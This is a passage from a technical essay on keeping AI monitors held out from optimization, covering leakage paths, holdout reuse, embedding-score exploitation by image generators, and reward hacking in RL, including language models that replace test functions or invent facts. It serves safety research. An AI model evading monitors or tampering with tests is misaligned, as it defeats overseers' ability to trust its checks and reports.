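The finding on pretraining is directly relevant to robust encoders. In an ensemble of CLIP, FARE² and FARE⁴, all three models come from one pretraining run, and both FARE encoders are trained to imitate the original CLIP. The FARE encoders would add protection against invisible noise but would probably share CLIP's other weaknesses. Replacing one of the three with a robust version of DINO would make the ensemble less convenient for zero-shot use, since DINO has no text encoder, but it would add a model trained on different data with a different method.

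## What it takes to keep a monitor held out

A generator trained against an ensemble can learn to exploit the errors of every member. An operator who wants an unbiased check therefore needs at least one held-out monitor, whose output plays no part in training or selecting any model. Leaving the monitor out of the reward is not enough, because developers can respond to its output in many other ways.

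### The paths to close

An optimization loop is any process that changes or selects a model in response to a monitor's output. A training program or a person can run the loop, and it counts as one even if nobody intends to evade the monitor. The table lists seven ways a household-scene monitor could end up in such a loop.

| Path | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward | The generator earns more reward for scenes with a low alarm score. |
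| Gradient | The training program computes how each weight of the generator affects the alarm score, and adjusts the weights to lower it. |
| Filtering | The developer deletes flagged scenes and trains on the rest. |
| Checkpoint choice | The developer saves 16 versions of the generator during training and releases the one with the fewest alarms. |
| Early stopping | The developer ends training when the alarm rate begins to rise. |
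| Tuning | The developer tries several learning rates and keeps the one with the fewest alarms. |
| Redesign | The developer changes the generator after each failed audit and tries again until it passes. |

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) counts dropping a flagged example as a training intervention, just like a negative reward. This is easy to overlook because filtering resembles data cleaning, and a monitor's influence through people's decisions is even easier to overlook. Statisticians have the same problem with a holdout set, the data they keep apart from training to measure a model's accuracy. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that tuning, stopping conditions and an analyst's decisions can all make a model depend on the holdout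 set. The measured accuracy can then be too high, even though the model never trained on that data.

### Indirect leaks

An audit monitor can lose much of its value if it makes the same errors as the in-loop monitor, even if nobody ever acts on its output. If the in-loop monitor uses CLIP and the audit monitor uses FARE⁴, which is trained to imitate CLIP, a generator that learns to mislead the first with posters will probably mislead the second too. Shared training data can have the same effect. For example, two nearest-neighbour monitors with the same 1,500 reference images share every labelling mistake in them. The operator therefore has to keep the audit monitor's output out of the loop and also choose an encoder and data that make its errors different from the in-loop monitor's.

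A monitor's output can also reach the generator through a dataset that someone else filtered. LAION, for example, filtered LAION-5B with its own detector. If a generator were trained on the remaining images, most of the unsafe content in its training data would be images that the detector had missed. The detector would then be poorly suited to auditing that generator, even if the generator's developer had never run it.

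*When is it Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy?* adds that a language model's training text from the internet may contain demonstrations of the test an auditor plans to use, and that the training objective may already include a similar test. An auditor therefore needs to know where the training data came from and how its builders filtered it, as well as what the developers did with the monitor.

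### Borderline cases

The hardest case for the definition is a monitor that an operator consults once, to decide whether to release a finished generator. That decision is technically a form of selection. But the developer has made only one candidate and could not have adapted it to a verdict that did not yet exist, so it is reasonable to treat the monitor as held out for that verdict. If the generator fails and the developer trains a replacement, the monitor is no longer held out for the replacement, because the first verdict has become a step in an optimization loop.

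A monitor that only produces reports stays held out as long as nobody changes the generator in response to them. This is hard to maintain when the reports are interesting. If an auditor tells the developers that the monitor found curtains over burners, they will want to fix the problem, and probably should. After they do, the next audit with the same monitor will be less informative about curtains.

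An operator might also use a monitor to remove hazardous scenes before training a robot in the rest, without telling the generator's developers which scenes were removed. The generator gets no feedback, but the monitor is not held out from the robot, because its output determined which scenes the robot trained in. It would therefore be a poor way to check whether the robot has learned to handle hazards.

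### Measuring leakage

One way to measure a leak is to count the different answers the monitor could have given. An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Using the monitor to choose among 16 checkpoints therefore leaks at most 4 bits, because the monitor contributes only the choice of checkpoint. A pass-or-fail verdict leaks at most 1 bit, and an alarm rate rounded to the nearest percent leaks at most 6.7 bits. A list of which of 1,000 scenes raised an alarm could leak 1,000 bits, and reinforcement learning on a million scenes with a yes-or-no alarm for each could leak a million.

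The limits on how much information each answer can leak add up, so ten rounds of choosing among 16 candidates leak at most 40 bits. An operator can bound the total by logging every answer that reaches anyone who can influence the generator. The log doesn't cover indirect leaks, such as those through a shared encoder.

Even a few bits of information from the monitor can matter when choosing which checkpoint to release. Picking the best of n independent candidates makes any outcome at most n times as likely. If one checkpoint in 10,000 evades the monitor, choosing among 16 raises the chance of releasing such a checkpoint from 0.01% to at most 0.16%. If one in 20 evades it, and those checkpoints always have the lowest alarm rates, choosing the lowest alarm rate among 16 raises the chance from 5% to 56%.

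Researchers often use an average measure instead, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what selection produces and what the model produces without it. The standard formula for the best of n samples is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats (units based on natural logarithms), or about 2.65 bits. To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's possible outputs that score worse than a given sample. For a single random sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has a u below some value only if all n do, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over that density gives the formula. The result is lower than 4 bits because selection makes only the very best outputs 16 times as likely. It raises the probability of other good outputs by less, and it makes outputs below roughly the top 17% less likely.

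The formula is an upper bound, although many papers have treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved the bound and showed that it is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the n samples. The paper's counterexample to exactness is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The divergence can't exceed ln 2 (1 bit) however many samples one draws, but the formula keeps growing with n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to a broader class of models, including the diffusion models behind many image generators.

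These results all assume that the n samples are independent. Checkpoints from one training run are not independent because they share most of their training. For them, 1.835 nats is only a rough guide, though the limit of 4 bits still holds.

### What a leak does to an audit

Suppose an auditor keeps a secret list of prompts, has each new generator make one scene from each prompt, and reports the share of scenes that the monitor flags. With n randomly chosen prompts, the probability that this share is more than 5 percentage points away from the alarm rate over all possible prompts is at most

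2 · exp(−2 · 0.05² · n)

For 2,000 prompts, that is about 0.009%. But the formula assumes that the developers made the generator without any information from earlier audits on the same prompts. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the developers had k bits of such information, the probability of a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ times as high. With k bits, the developers can receive only 2ᵏ different sequences of answers, and each sequence leads them to one generator. Adding up the failure probabilities of all these generators gives the bound.

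With 2,000 prompts, the bound on the probability of a misleading result is still only 0.15% after a leak of 4 bits. After a leak of 40 bits, it is far above 100% and guarantees nothing. The auditor can compensate by adding about 139 prompts for each leaked bit. Keeping the probability below 1% takes about 1,060 prompts without a leak, 1,600 after a leak of 4 bits, and 6,600 after a leak of 40.

This keeps the estimate of the alarm rate accurate, but the monitor can still miss hazards. If the generator has learned to hide papers on the stove behind an open cupboard door, the auditor will measure a low alarm rate, even on fresh prompts, although the hazards are still there.

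The same proof applies to the monitor itself if the operator picks it at random from a secret pool. Suppose any fixed generator would fool at most 10% of the monitors in the pool. A leak of 4 bits raises that limit to 160%, which guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and real developers would rarely extract so much from four bits. Still, extra prompts can make up for a leak about the test prompts but not for a leak about the monitor's blind spots.

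### Reusing a holdout set

Dwork and colleagues used a simulation to show the danger of carelessly reusing a holdout set. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the best 500 into a classifier. The labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. This one scored over 63% on the holdout set because the analyst had used that set to choose the attributes.

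Their remedy, called Thresholdout, stands between the developers and the holdout set. In an audit of a world generator, it could work as follows:

1. The developers submit a generator with their own estimate of its alarm rate.
2. Thresholdout measures the alarm rate on the secret prompts and compares it with the estimate.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it simply returns the developers' estimate.
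4. If they differ by more, it returns the measured rate with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the original version, the estimate comes from the training data, but Dwork and colleagues note that any other source would work. The in-loop monitor's alarm rate is a natural choice. Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points and the in-loop monitor flags 2% of the scenes. If the audit monitor flags 3%, the developers will usually get back only the 2% they already had. If it flags 15%, they will get a figure near 15% and use up one unit of their budget.

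The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them use up budget. The budget can grow only about as fast as the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) cites this limit in proposing an alternative. Thresholdout's guarantee also assumes that the holdout examples are independent random draws from a single fixed distribution, that each result lies between 0 and 1, and that developers have no other access to the secret data. The distribution changes if, for example, customers start to order restaurant kitchens instead of family homes, and the old prompts then no longer represent what the generator will make.

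A simpler method, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers and limits how many of them can be failures. If a developer goes through 99 audits with at most two failures, there are only about 5,000 possible records of passes and failures, so the whole record carries about 12 bits instead of 99. Expected passes leak very little information. A developer who keeps failing and retrying soon uses up the allowed failures.

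### The Ladder

Machine-learning competitions face a similar problem, because teams submit many models and see each one's score on a hidden test set. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed publishing a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the team sees its previous best again.

Suppose the score is the alarm rate, the best so far is 12%, and the margin is 1 point. If a new generator scores 11.5%, the Ladder still reports 12%. If it scores 9.4%, the Ladder reports 9%, because it also rounds to whole multiples of the margin. Developers therefore can't learn from small chance fluctuations.

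With n test examples and k submissions, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it barely grows with the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt compare the Ladder with the method used by Kaggle, a competition platform that rounded scores and limited how often teams could submit. Under Kaggle's method, the error could grow with the square root of k. In a simulated attack to inflate the score, Kaggle's method quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder stayed accurate. On real submissions from one Kaggle competition, the two methods differed little because the teams had hardly overfitted.

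The worst-case guarantee requires many prompts, however. For 1,000 submissions and a margin of 5 points, Blum and Hardt's proof allows for a leak of about 358 bits. Each bit adds 139 prompts, so an auditor would need about 51,000 prompts to keep the sampling error below 5 points with 99% confidence.

The Ladder also assumes independent test examples, a bounded score, and, in its simplest form, one account per team. With several accounts, a team can collect more information than the Ladder is designed to release. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten groups within a company that submit separately and share their results would count as ten accounts.

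Neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder keeps a monitor held out. A developer who uses the Ladder to lower the alarm rate from 12% to 3% has still optimized the generator against the monitor. The Ladder ensures only that 3% is close to the monitor's true alarm rate.

### Why validating differs from training

Counting bits treats a rejected model much like any other feedback. MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that rejecting finished models also differs in kind from training against a detector. He writes about misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended, but his argument applies to any flaw.

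Suppose half of all training runs produce a flawed generator. The monitor flags 90% of flawed runs and 10% of sound ones, and the developer discards every run it flags. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 flawed and 450 sound ones pass, so 10% of the runs that pass are flawed.

If the first run fails, the developer can start another, and independent reruns don't change the 10% chance that the run that eventually passes is flawed. The first run has a 5% chance of being flawed and passing. It also has a 50% chance of failing, in which case the second run has the same 5% chance of being flawed and passing, which adds 2.5%. The third adds 1.25%, and so on, for a total of 10%. Repeating the test doesn't make it less reliable, because each new run doesn't depend on the earlier verdicts.

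Now suppose the developer trains against the monitor, and the training removes no flaws but teaches flawed generators to evade it.

| Use of the monitor | Flawed runs that pass | Sound runs that pass | Flawed share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting finished runs | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 10% |
| Training, which cuts the flag rate on flawed runs to 10% | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 50% |

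The monitor now flags flawed and sound runs equally often, so passing the test provides no information and the probability returns to 50%.

MacDermott explains the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first who can do it turns out to speak French. Bob uses the same test but puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize in advance, so the next passer-by prepares by looking up the translation.

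In MacDermott's numerical example, 90% of training ideas lead to misaligned models, and a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Resampling ideas until one passes gives a 50% chance of an aligned model. He thinks training against the test would probably leave the chance at 10%, because he assumes that every misaligned model that fails has a neighbour with nearly the same weights that passes. The 50% follows from the assumed percentages, but the 10% is, as he acknowledges, a judgment about what training would do.

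He also concedes that real validation is not pure resampling, because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually aim for the highest score rather than any passing score. He expects this to cause much less overfitting than training does, but still some. The argument is also weak when aligned models are rare and the test barely distinguishes them from misaligned ones. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the rest, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

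### When reruns are not independent

Several replies to MacDermott object that reruns are not independent, because the same people usually produce all of them with similar ideas and data. One failure therefore makes it more likely that the whole approach is bad.

Suppose the developer's method is either good, with 10% of its runs flawed, or bad, with 90% flawed, and each is equally likely. Before any test, a run again has a 50% chance of being flawed, and if the first run passes, that chance falls to 10%. But if the first run fails, there is an 82% chance that the method is bad, and a second run that passes has a 26% chance of being flawed. After two failures, a third run that passes has a 41% chance of being flawed.

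A later run can pass without the monitor becoming less accurate or the generator learning to evade it. The earlier failures are still evidence about the method, so an operator should ask how many attempts came before the successful audit. Redesigning the generator between attempts makes the later results harder to interpret, because the redesign may have removed the flaw or only the features that revealed it.

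### The case for training against the monitor

A monitor that never influences training cannot reduce the fault it detects and can only help the developer discard flawed runs. If 99% of runs were flawed in the example above, the developer would need about nine runs to get one that passed, and that run would still have a 92% chance of being flawed. *When is it Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, adds that organizations can afford to discard only a limited number of expensive runs. If the budget covers only one run, making that run sound may matter more than preserving an accurate test.

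The reply states the trade-off with Bayes' rule:

odds of a flaw after passing = odds of a flaw before × (pass rate of flawed runs / pass rate of sound runs)

Training against the monitor usually worsens the last factor, because more flawed runs pass. It can still improve the result if it lowers the odds of a flaw by a larger factor. In the example, rejecting finished runs leaves a 10% chance that a passing run is flawed. If training cuts the flawed share from 50% to 5% but makes the monitor useless as a test, that chance falls to 5%. If training cuts the flawed share to 20% and the flag rate on flawed runs to 60%, the chance is 10% again.

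Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more general argument for studying such training. Quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he points out that all training puts optimization pressure on some imperfect measure of good behavior, so whether a particular measure is safe to train on is an empirical question. The same essay quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. Both effects can occur together. Wong and colleagues found that monitors that gave models more feedback suppressed cheating more but were also evaded more often.

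As a middle course, the reply to MacDermott also recommends testing the results of throwaway runs and dropping the training ideas that do badly. It describes this as strictly better than resampling blindly. That is probably true for finding a good method, but the developer would also be redesigning in response to a monitor's output, and so would need another monitor to audit the final generator.

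The monitor used in training can't show which side is right in a given case. If training removes every flaw, that monitor flags 10% of runs, all of them false alarms. If training removes no flaws and only teaches evasion, it also flags 10%, as in the table. A held-out monitor that kept its original error rates would flag 10% of runs if training had removed every flaw and 50% if it had only taught evasion.

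## What happens when image generators are optimized against embedding scores

Researchers have optimized image generators against one encoder's score and then checked the results with other encoders. Most of these scores measure image quality rather than hazards. The optimized score usually improved far more than the other encoders' scores, which sometimes got worse.

### The Fréchet distance

The most common score compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. An encoder embeds both sets. One then computes the mean μ of each set's embeddings and their covariance Σ, a table showing how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The Fréchet distance is

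FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

where r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the table. For embeddings with a single entry, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real kitchens have mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and generated ones have mean 4 and standard deviation 1, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. A generator that made the same average kitchen every time would match the mean but have no variation, so its distance would be 4.

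The score therefore rewards both realism and variety, and it doesn't need a real counterpart for each generated image. The standard version is Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower scores are better. It uses 2,048 features from Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and usually 50,000 images per set.

However, a Fréchet distance detects rare flaws poorly. Suppose 1% of generated kitchens have a hazard that shifts one entry of the embedding by 1, and that this entry has a standard deviation of 1. The mean then moves by only 0.01, and the distance rises by about 0.0001.

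### Improving the score without changing the generator

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) lowered the FID of StyleGAN2, a generator of human faces, just by choosing which images to count. ImageNet has no class for faces, and they found that FID was most sensitive to regions outside the face, which often contained objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

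The team generated 250,000 faces and gave each one a sampling weight. They adjusted the weights to minimize FID, then used them to draw 50,000 images. The table gives the Fréchet distance under four encoders. Only the percentage changes can be compared between rows.

| Encoder | Random images | Selected images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (optimized) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
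| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

The selected faces showed no clear improvement, although a 60% drop in FID would normally count as a breakthrough. Images with the largest and smallest weights had visible flaws about equally often. The distance computed with CLIP features, which played no part in the selection, hardly changed. The distance computed with ResNet-50 features fell by more than a third, probably because ResNet-50 had learned the same ImageNet classes as Inception. On four other datasets, FID fell by 42% to 72% and the CLIP distance by 5% to 11%.

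The same problem can occur by accident. Another generator, Projected FastGAN, reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2, although its faces were more distorted. It was trained using an ImageNet classifier, which probably taught it to reproduce the features that FID measures. The leak was indirect, because FID uses a different network that had learned the same classes. The CLIP distance correctly ranked StyleGAN2 as better.

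### Which encoders agree with people

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared such scores with human judgment for 41 generators. More than 1,000 participants judged whether individual images were real or generated, and a generator's realism was the share of its images that they mistook for real. FID did not correlate strongly with this measure except on CIFAR10's small photographs. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 largely removed the discrepancy, and the researchers recommended the switch.

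A large CLIP encoder also agreed better with people than Inception did, but it concentrated on the main objects in an image. Stein and colleagues attribute this to captions that leave out finer details. A household monitor would have the same problem with a small hazard at the edge of a kitchen.

The comparison may overstate DINOv2's advantage. For each generator, the team used the checkpoint and settings with the lowest FID, which optimized the results for FID but not for the DINOv2 score. The DINOv2 score might stop matching human judgments if developers started to optimize against it.

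### Scores in current use

FID is still common in 2026, but it no longer distinguishes the best generators from real photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) reports that real photographs from ImageNet's validation set have an FID of 1.68 against the training set. Many recent generators score around or below 1.5, even though people can still tell their images from real ones.

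Yang and colleagues therefore divide each distance by the distance for real validation photographs, so that real photographs always score 1. They then average this ratio over six encoders, including Inception, DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP. They present the average as more robust than FID but not as a replacement for human judges.

Other work warns against relying on Fréchet distances to approve a change to a generator. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) points out that more sampling steps can improve individual images while worsening FID. For video, developers compute the same distance with I3D, a network trained to recognize actions. Some researchers propose replacing I3D with self-supervised video encoders, which are more sensitive to motion.

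### Training on the distance itself

For years, researchers used FID to evaluate generators but considered it impractical as a training loss, because a reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of images and a training step handles perhaps a thousand. Yang and colleagues solved this by keeping running averages of the statistics of recent images. Each step updates these averages with 1,024 new images and computes gradients only for those.

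The method was applied to pMF-B, a small generator pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the distance relative to real photographs under four encoders, after training on different scores. MAE is an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Score used in training | Inception | DINOv2 | SigLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 10.13 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
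| SigLIP | 4.60 | 4.27 | 3.61 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 4.65 | 6.94 | 9.81 |

Training on Inception cut the Inception ratio by 76% but the CLIP ratio by only 10%. Measured with CLIP, the generated images were still 21 times as far from the training photographs as real validation photographs were. An auditor with only the Inception ratio would conclude that the generated images were closer than the validation photographs.

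Optimization also brought real improvements, especially when it used several encoders. Training on three encoders cut the CLIP ratio by 58% and the DINOv2 ratio by 54%, although neither encoder was used in training. In a separate study, people preferred images from generators trained this way to those from the original generators, but they still preferred real photographs.

Disagreement between encoders doesn't show which one is right. Training on SigLIP alone more than doubled the Inception ratio, but the other scores improved, and Yang and colleagues saw better object structure in the images. An operator using Inception as the held-out check would have gotten a false alarm about image quality.

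### Where the curves separate

Longer training can make the held-out score worse. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained another generator, JiT-B, on the Inception distance. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while the held-out CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. Yang and colleagues' standard runs last about 63,000 to 125,000 steps, so this can happen in a run of ordinary length.

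A second experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that a generator could exploit Inception directly. They left pMF-B's weights unchanged and searched for one noise pattern to add to every image it generated. The pattern was plainly visible, but adding it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

Their remedy, AdvFD, changes one of the encoders during training. It alternates between two steps:

1. Update the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance under three fixed encoders and one trainable encoder.
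2. Update the trainable encoder to increase the distance between real and generated images, so that it learns to detect flaws the fixed encoders miss.

The trainable encoder could increase the distance in the second step without detecting anything new, because multiplying its embeddings by a constant c multiplies the distance by c². AdvFD prevents this by rescaling the embeddings so that those of real images always have a standard spread.

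Trained with only the three fixed encoders, JiT-B had an FID of 1.00. Under three encoders left out of training, its images were on average 8.45 times as far from the training photographs as real ones were. AdvFD lowered the FID to 0.79 and the average ratio to 6.03, so exploitation of a fixed encoder explains part of the gap, but most of it remained.

An operator could similarly retrain an in-loop hazard monitor as the generator changes. But AdvFD needs only real and generated images to find differences between them, while retraining a hazard monitor requires new labels for the flaws it missed. If the real images also include papers beside lit stoves, matching them does not train the generator to remove the hazard.

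### Tuning on a reward for each image

Fréchet distances apply to sets of images, but developers also tune generators on a reward for each image. The reward can be the CLIP similarity between an image and its prompt, or the score from a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which images people prefer, such as HPSv2 or PickScore.

There are two main ways to use the reward:

- Direct-gradient tuning computes how each pixel of the finished image affects the reward, and from this how each of the generator's weights does. The generator gets the same kind of information as a white-box attacker.
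- Reinforcement learning needs only the scores of finished images, so it also works with rewards that have no usable gradient.

Both methods extend to video, with a reward for individual frames or for a whole clip.

Either method can lead to reward hacking. For example, *GARDO* (2025) describes training with a reward for text that software can read in the image. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised that reward at the expense of image quality. A common safeguard subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original generator:

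objective = average reward − β · KL(new generator ‖ original generator)

A larger β leaves less room for exploiting the reward, but also less room for real improvement.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked several scores while training Janus-Pro-1B, a text-to-image model. When the reward came from an object detector, the reward rose steadily while scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. The images became simpler and more centred on single objects. Combining several rewards helped only partly.

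### Does a robust reward delay the separation?

A robust encoder should make it harder to raise the reward with noise, but a direct test would require tuning the same generator on CLIP and on FARE. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, tested a related idea that leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. Their method, RSA-FT, replaces the reward r(x) with the lowest reward near the image:

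r̃(x) = min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ)

This is the inner search of adversarial training, applied while the generator trains. RSA-FT approximates this search with a single step against the reward's gradient, and it also slightly perturbs the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the reward. The generator then gains little from an image whose high reward disappears after a small change.

Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with several direct-gradient methods, including AlignProp and ReFL. They did not use PickScore or ImageReward, another preference model, for tuning. Higher scores are better on all three.

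| Tuning | HPSv2 (optimized) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp + RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL + RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

AlignProp without RSA-FT raised HPSv2 but lowered PickScore, a sign of mild reward hacking, although ImageReward rose. With RSA-FT, all three scores ended well above the untuned generator's.

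However, ReFL without RSA-FT raised HPSv2 by more than 11 points and both held-out scores rose too, so a large gain in the optimized score doesn't always come with a loss elsewhere. RSA-FT added little to ReFL, so its large effect on AlignProp may partly reflect how poorly AlignProp did on its own. The agreement between HPSv2 and PickScore is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both are fine-tuned from CLIP and may share errors.

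These scores were measured after tuning, so they don't show whether RSA-FT prevents a separation or only postpones it. Kim and Sim also measured how sharply the reward drops near the generated images during one training run. Sharper drops went with lower held-out scores, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Sharpness could serve as an early warning that needs no held-out monitor, but it would miss a poster above the stove if the reward stayed stable around images with the poster.

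Kim and Sim consider it impractical to train a robust reward model for human preferences, because it would require a more expressive model and more labelled data. FARE needs no labels, so that objection applies less to an embedding monitor. Kim and Sim also cite an earlier finding that robust classifiers are better than ordinary ones at guiding a diffusion model towards good images. A FARE encoder would therefore probably delay separation caused by noise, but it would do much less against new arrangements of objects.

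### CLIP as a reward for agents

An agent in a simulated world usually can't add noise to its camera image and can change the image only by acting, so experiments with agents show more clearly what happens when an encoder misjudges visible content. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot with a reward equal to the CLIP similarity between its rendered image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

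The team picked the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward for each of eight tasks, and one person then judged 100 attempts at each. An attempt counted as a success if the robot held the right pose at least half the time. The success rate was 100% for five tasks, including kneeling and doing the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for crossed arms and for standing on one leg.

Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the robot couldn't stand on one leg because it has round feet. They suggest that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. If so, a robot that stood still would get almost the full reward. This weakness resembles CLIP's difficulty with the positions of objects, and robust training would not correct it.

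The encoder's size and the scene's appearance also mattered. For kneeling, the largest CLIP model gave a 100% success rate, while three smaller ones, including a ViT-L/14, gave 0%. FARE's main encoder is also a ViT-L/14, so a robust reward might need a larger encoder to be useful. In another test, more realistic textures raised the kneeling success rate from 36% to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%.

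The team also tried to remove irrelevant content from the reward. They wrote a baseline description, "a humanoid robot", and drew a line between its embedding and the goal's. Moving the image's embedding partway towards that line reduces differences unrelated to the goal. The adjusted reward agreed better with human labels. A household monitor could use "a kitchen" as its baseline and "papers beside a lit stove" as its goal, which might reduce the effect of an aquarium or a poster on its score. But the adjustment would also remove useful information if the line missed part of what makes the scene hazardous.

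Later in 2023, *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* used an unmodified CLIP model to train a single agent on thousands of goals described in words. With so many goals, people can't easily check each one for failures like the crossed arms. Rocamonde and colleagues left the reward's robustness to optimization for future work and called independent monitoring crucial in practice.

### What carries over to world generators

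None of these experiments optimized a world generator against a hazard monitor, so any conclusion about that case is an inference. Gao and colleagues name video generation, the task most similar to world generation, as future work.

The selection result probably carries over most directly, because selection requires no change to the generator or to any image. A developer can raise an embedding score by keeping the scenes that most improve it, without making any scene safer.

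Whether a generator can exploit an embedding score with noise depends on how it makes images. A generator like *SceneSmith*, which places objects in a room, has little control over individual pixels if the operator does the rendering, so it would have to exploit the score through its choice of objects, textures and arrangements. A model that produces the pixels itself could learn something like the noise pattern that lowered FID, so a robust encoder would be more useful against this kind of model.

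The shift towards simpler images suggests another risk, that a generator of household images penalized for triggering alarms could learn to make nearly empty rooms. These rooms might really contain fewer hazards, so the alarm would be accurate, but a robot would learn little from them. An operator could detect this by tracking the number of objects per room.

A simulator would allow a more direct test than photographs do, because it records where every object is. Researchers could train a scene generator against a CLIP alarm and, every few thousand steps, compare the alarm rate with the share of scenes in which paper lies within a set distance of a lit burner. If the generator were evading the alarm, the alarm rate would fall without a matching fall in that share. Repeating the run with a FARE alarm would show whether its alarm rate tracks the share for longer, and by how much.

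## Whether evasion carries over to monitors outside training

A held-out monitor is useful only if it stays accurate while a model trains against a different monitor. The best-controlled evidence on this probably comes from language models rather than image encoders. Researchers can run each program a language model writes to check directly whether it works, while in experiments with image generators they have mostly had to compare one encoder's score with another's.

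The language-model experiments can show that a type of failure occurs and suggest what makes it more likely. We can't use them to predict how much accuracy a held-out image encoder would lose, because their monitors are language models that process text or small classifiers that take the trained model's internal activity as input, whereas an embedding monitor compares vectors from a separate network.

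### Proxy and reference rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) described the underlying problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judgment and treated its score, the reference reward, as the true quality of an answer. They then trained other reward models on its labels to serve as imperfect proxies, and optimized a language model against a proxy while recording both the proxy's score and the reference reward.

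The proxy reward kept rising as optimization went on, while the reference reward typically rose at first, then peaked and fell. For choosing the best of n answers, they fitted the reference reward with the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the exploitation of errors cancels that improvement. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the reference reward peaks at 0.83 when d is about 1.67, which corresponds to choosing among 43 answers. With 1,000 answers it is down to 0.66, even though the chosen answer has a higher proxy reward than before.

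The reference in that experiment was correct by definition, but the held-out monitor an operator would use in its place has errors of its own. If those errors overlap with the in-loop monitor's, the held-out score can keep improving after true quality has begun to fall.

### Judges that took no part in training

Wong and colleagues measured this overlap directly. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on three tasks that each had a loophole:

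- In the coding task, the model earned 3 points for a program that passed its tests and half a point for code that compiled. It could cheat by replacing the test function with its own.
- In the medical task, it earned the full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer, but also half of it for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess.
- In the biography task, the reward gave double weight to detail, so the model could gain by inventing facts.

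The team ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems. Without a monitor, all ten coding runs ended in cheating. In the biographies, the share of claims that a reference text supported fell from 23% to 11%, while the score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96.

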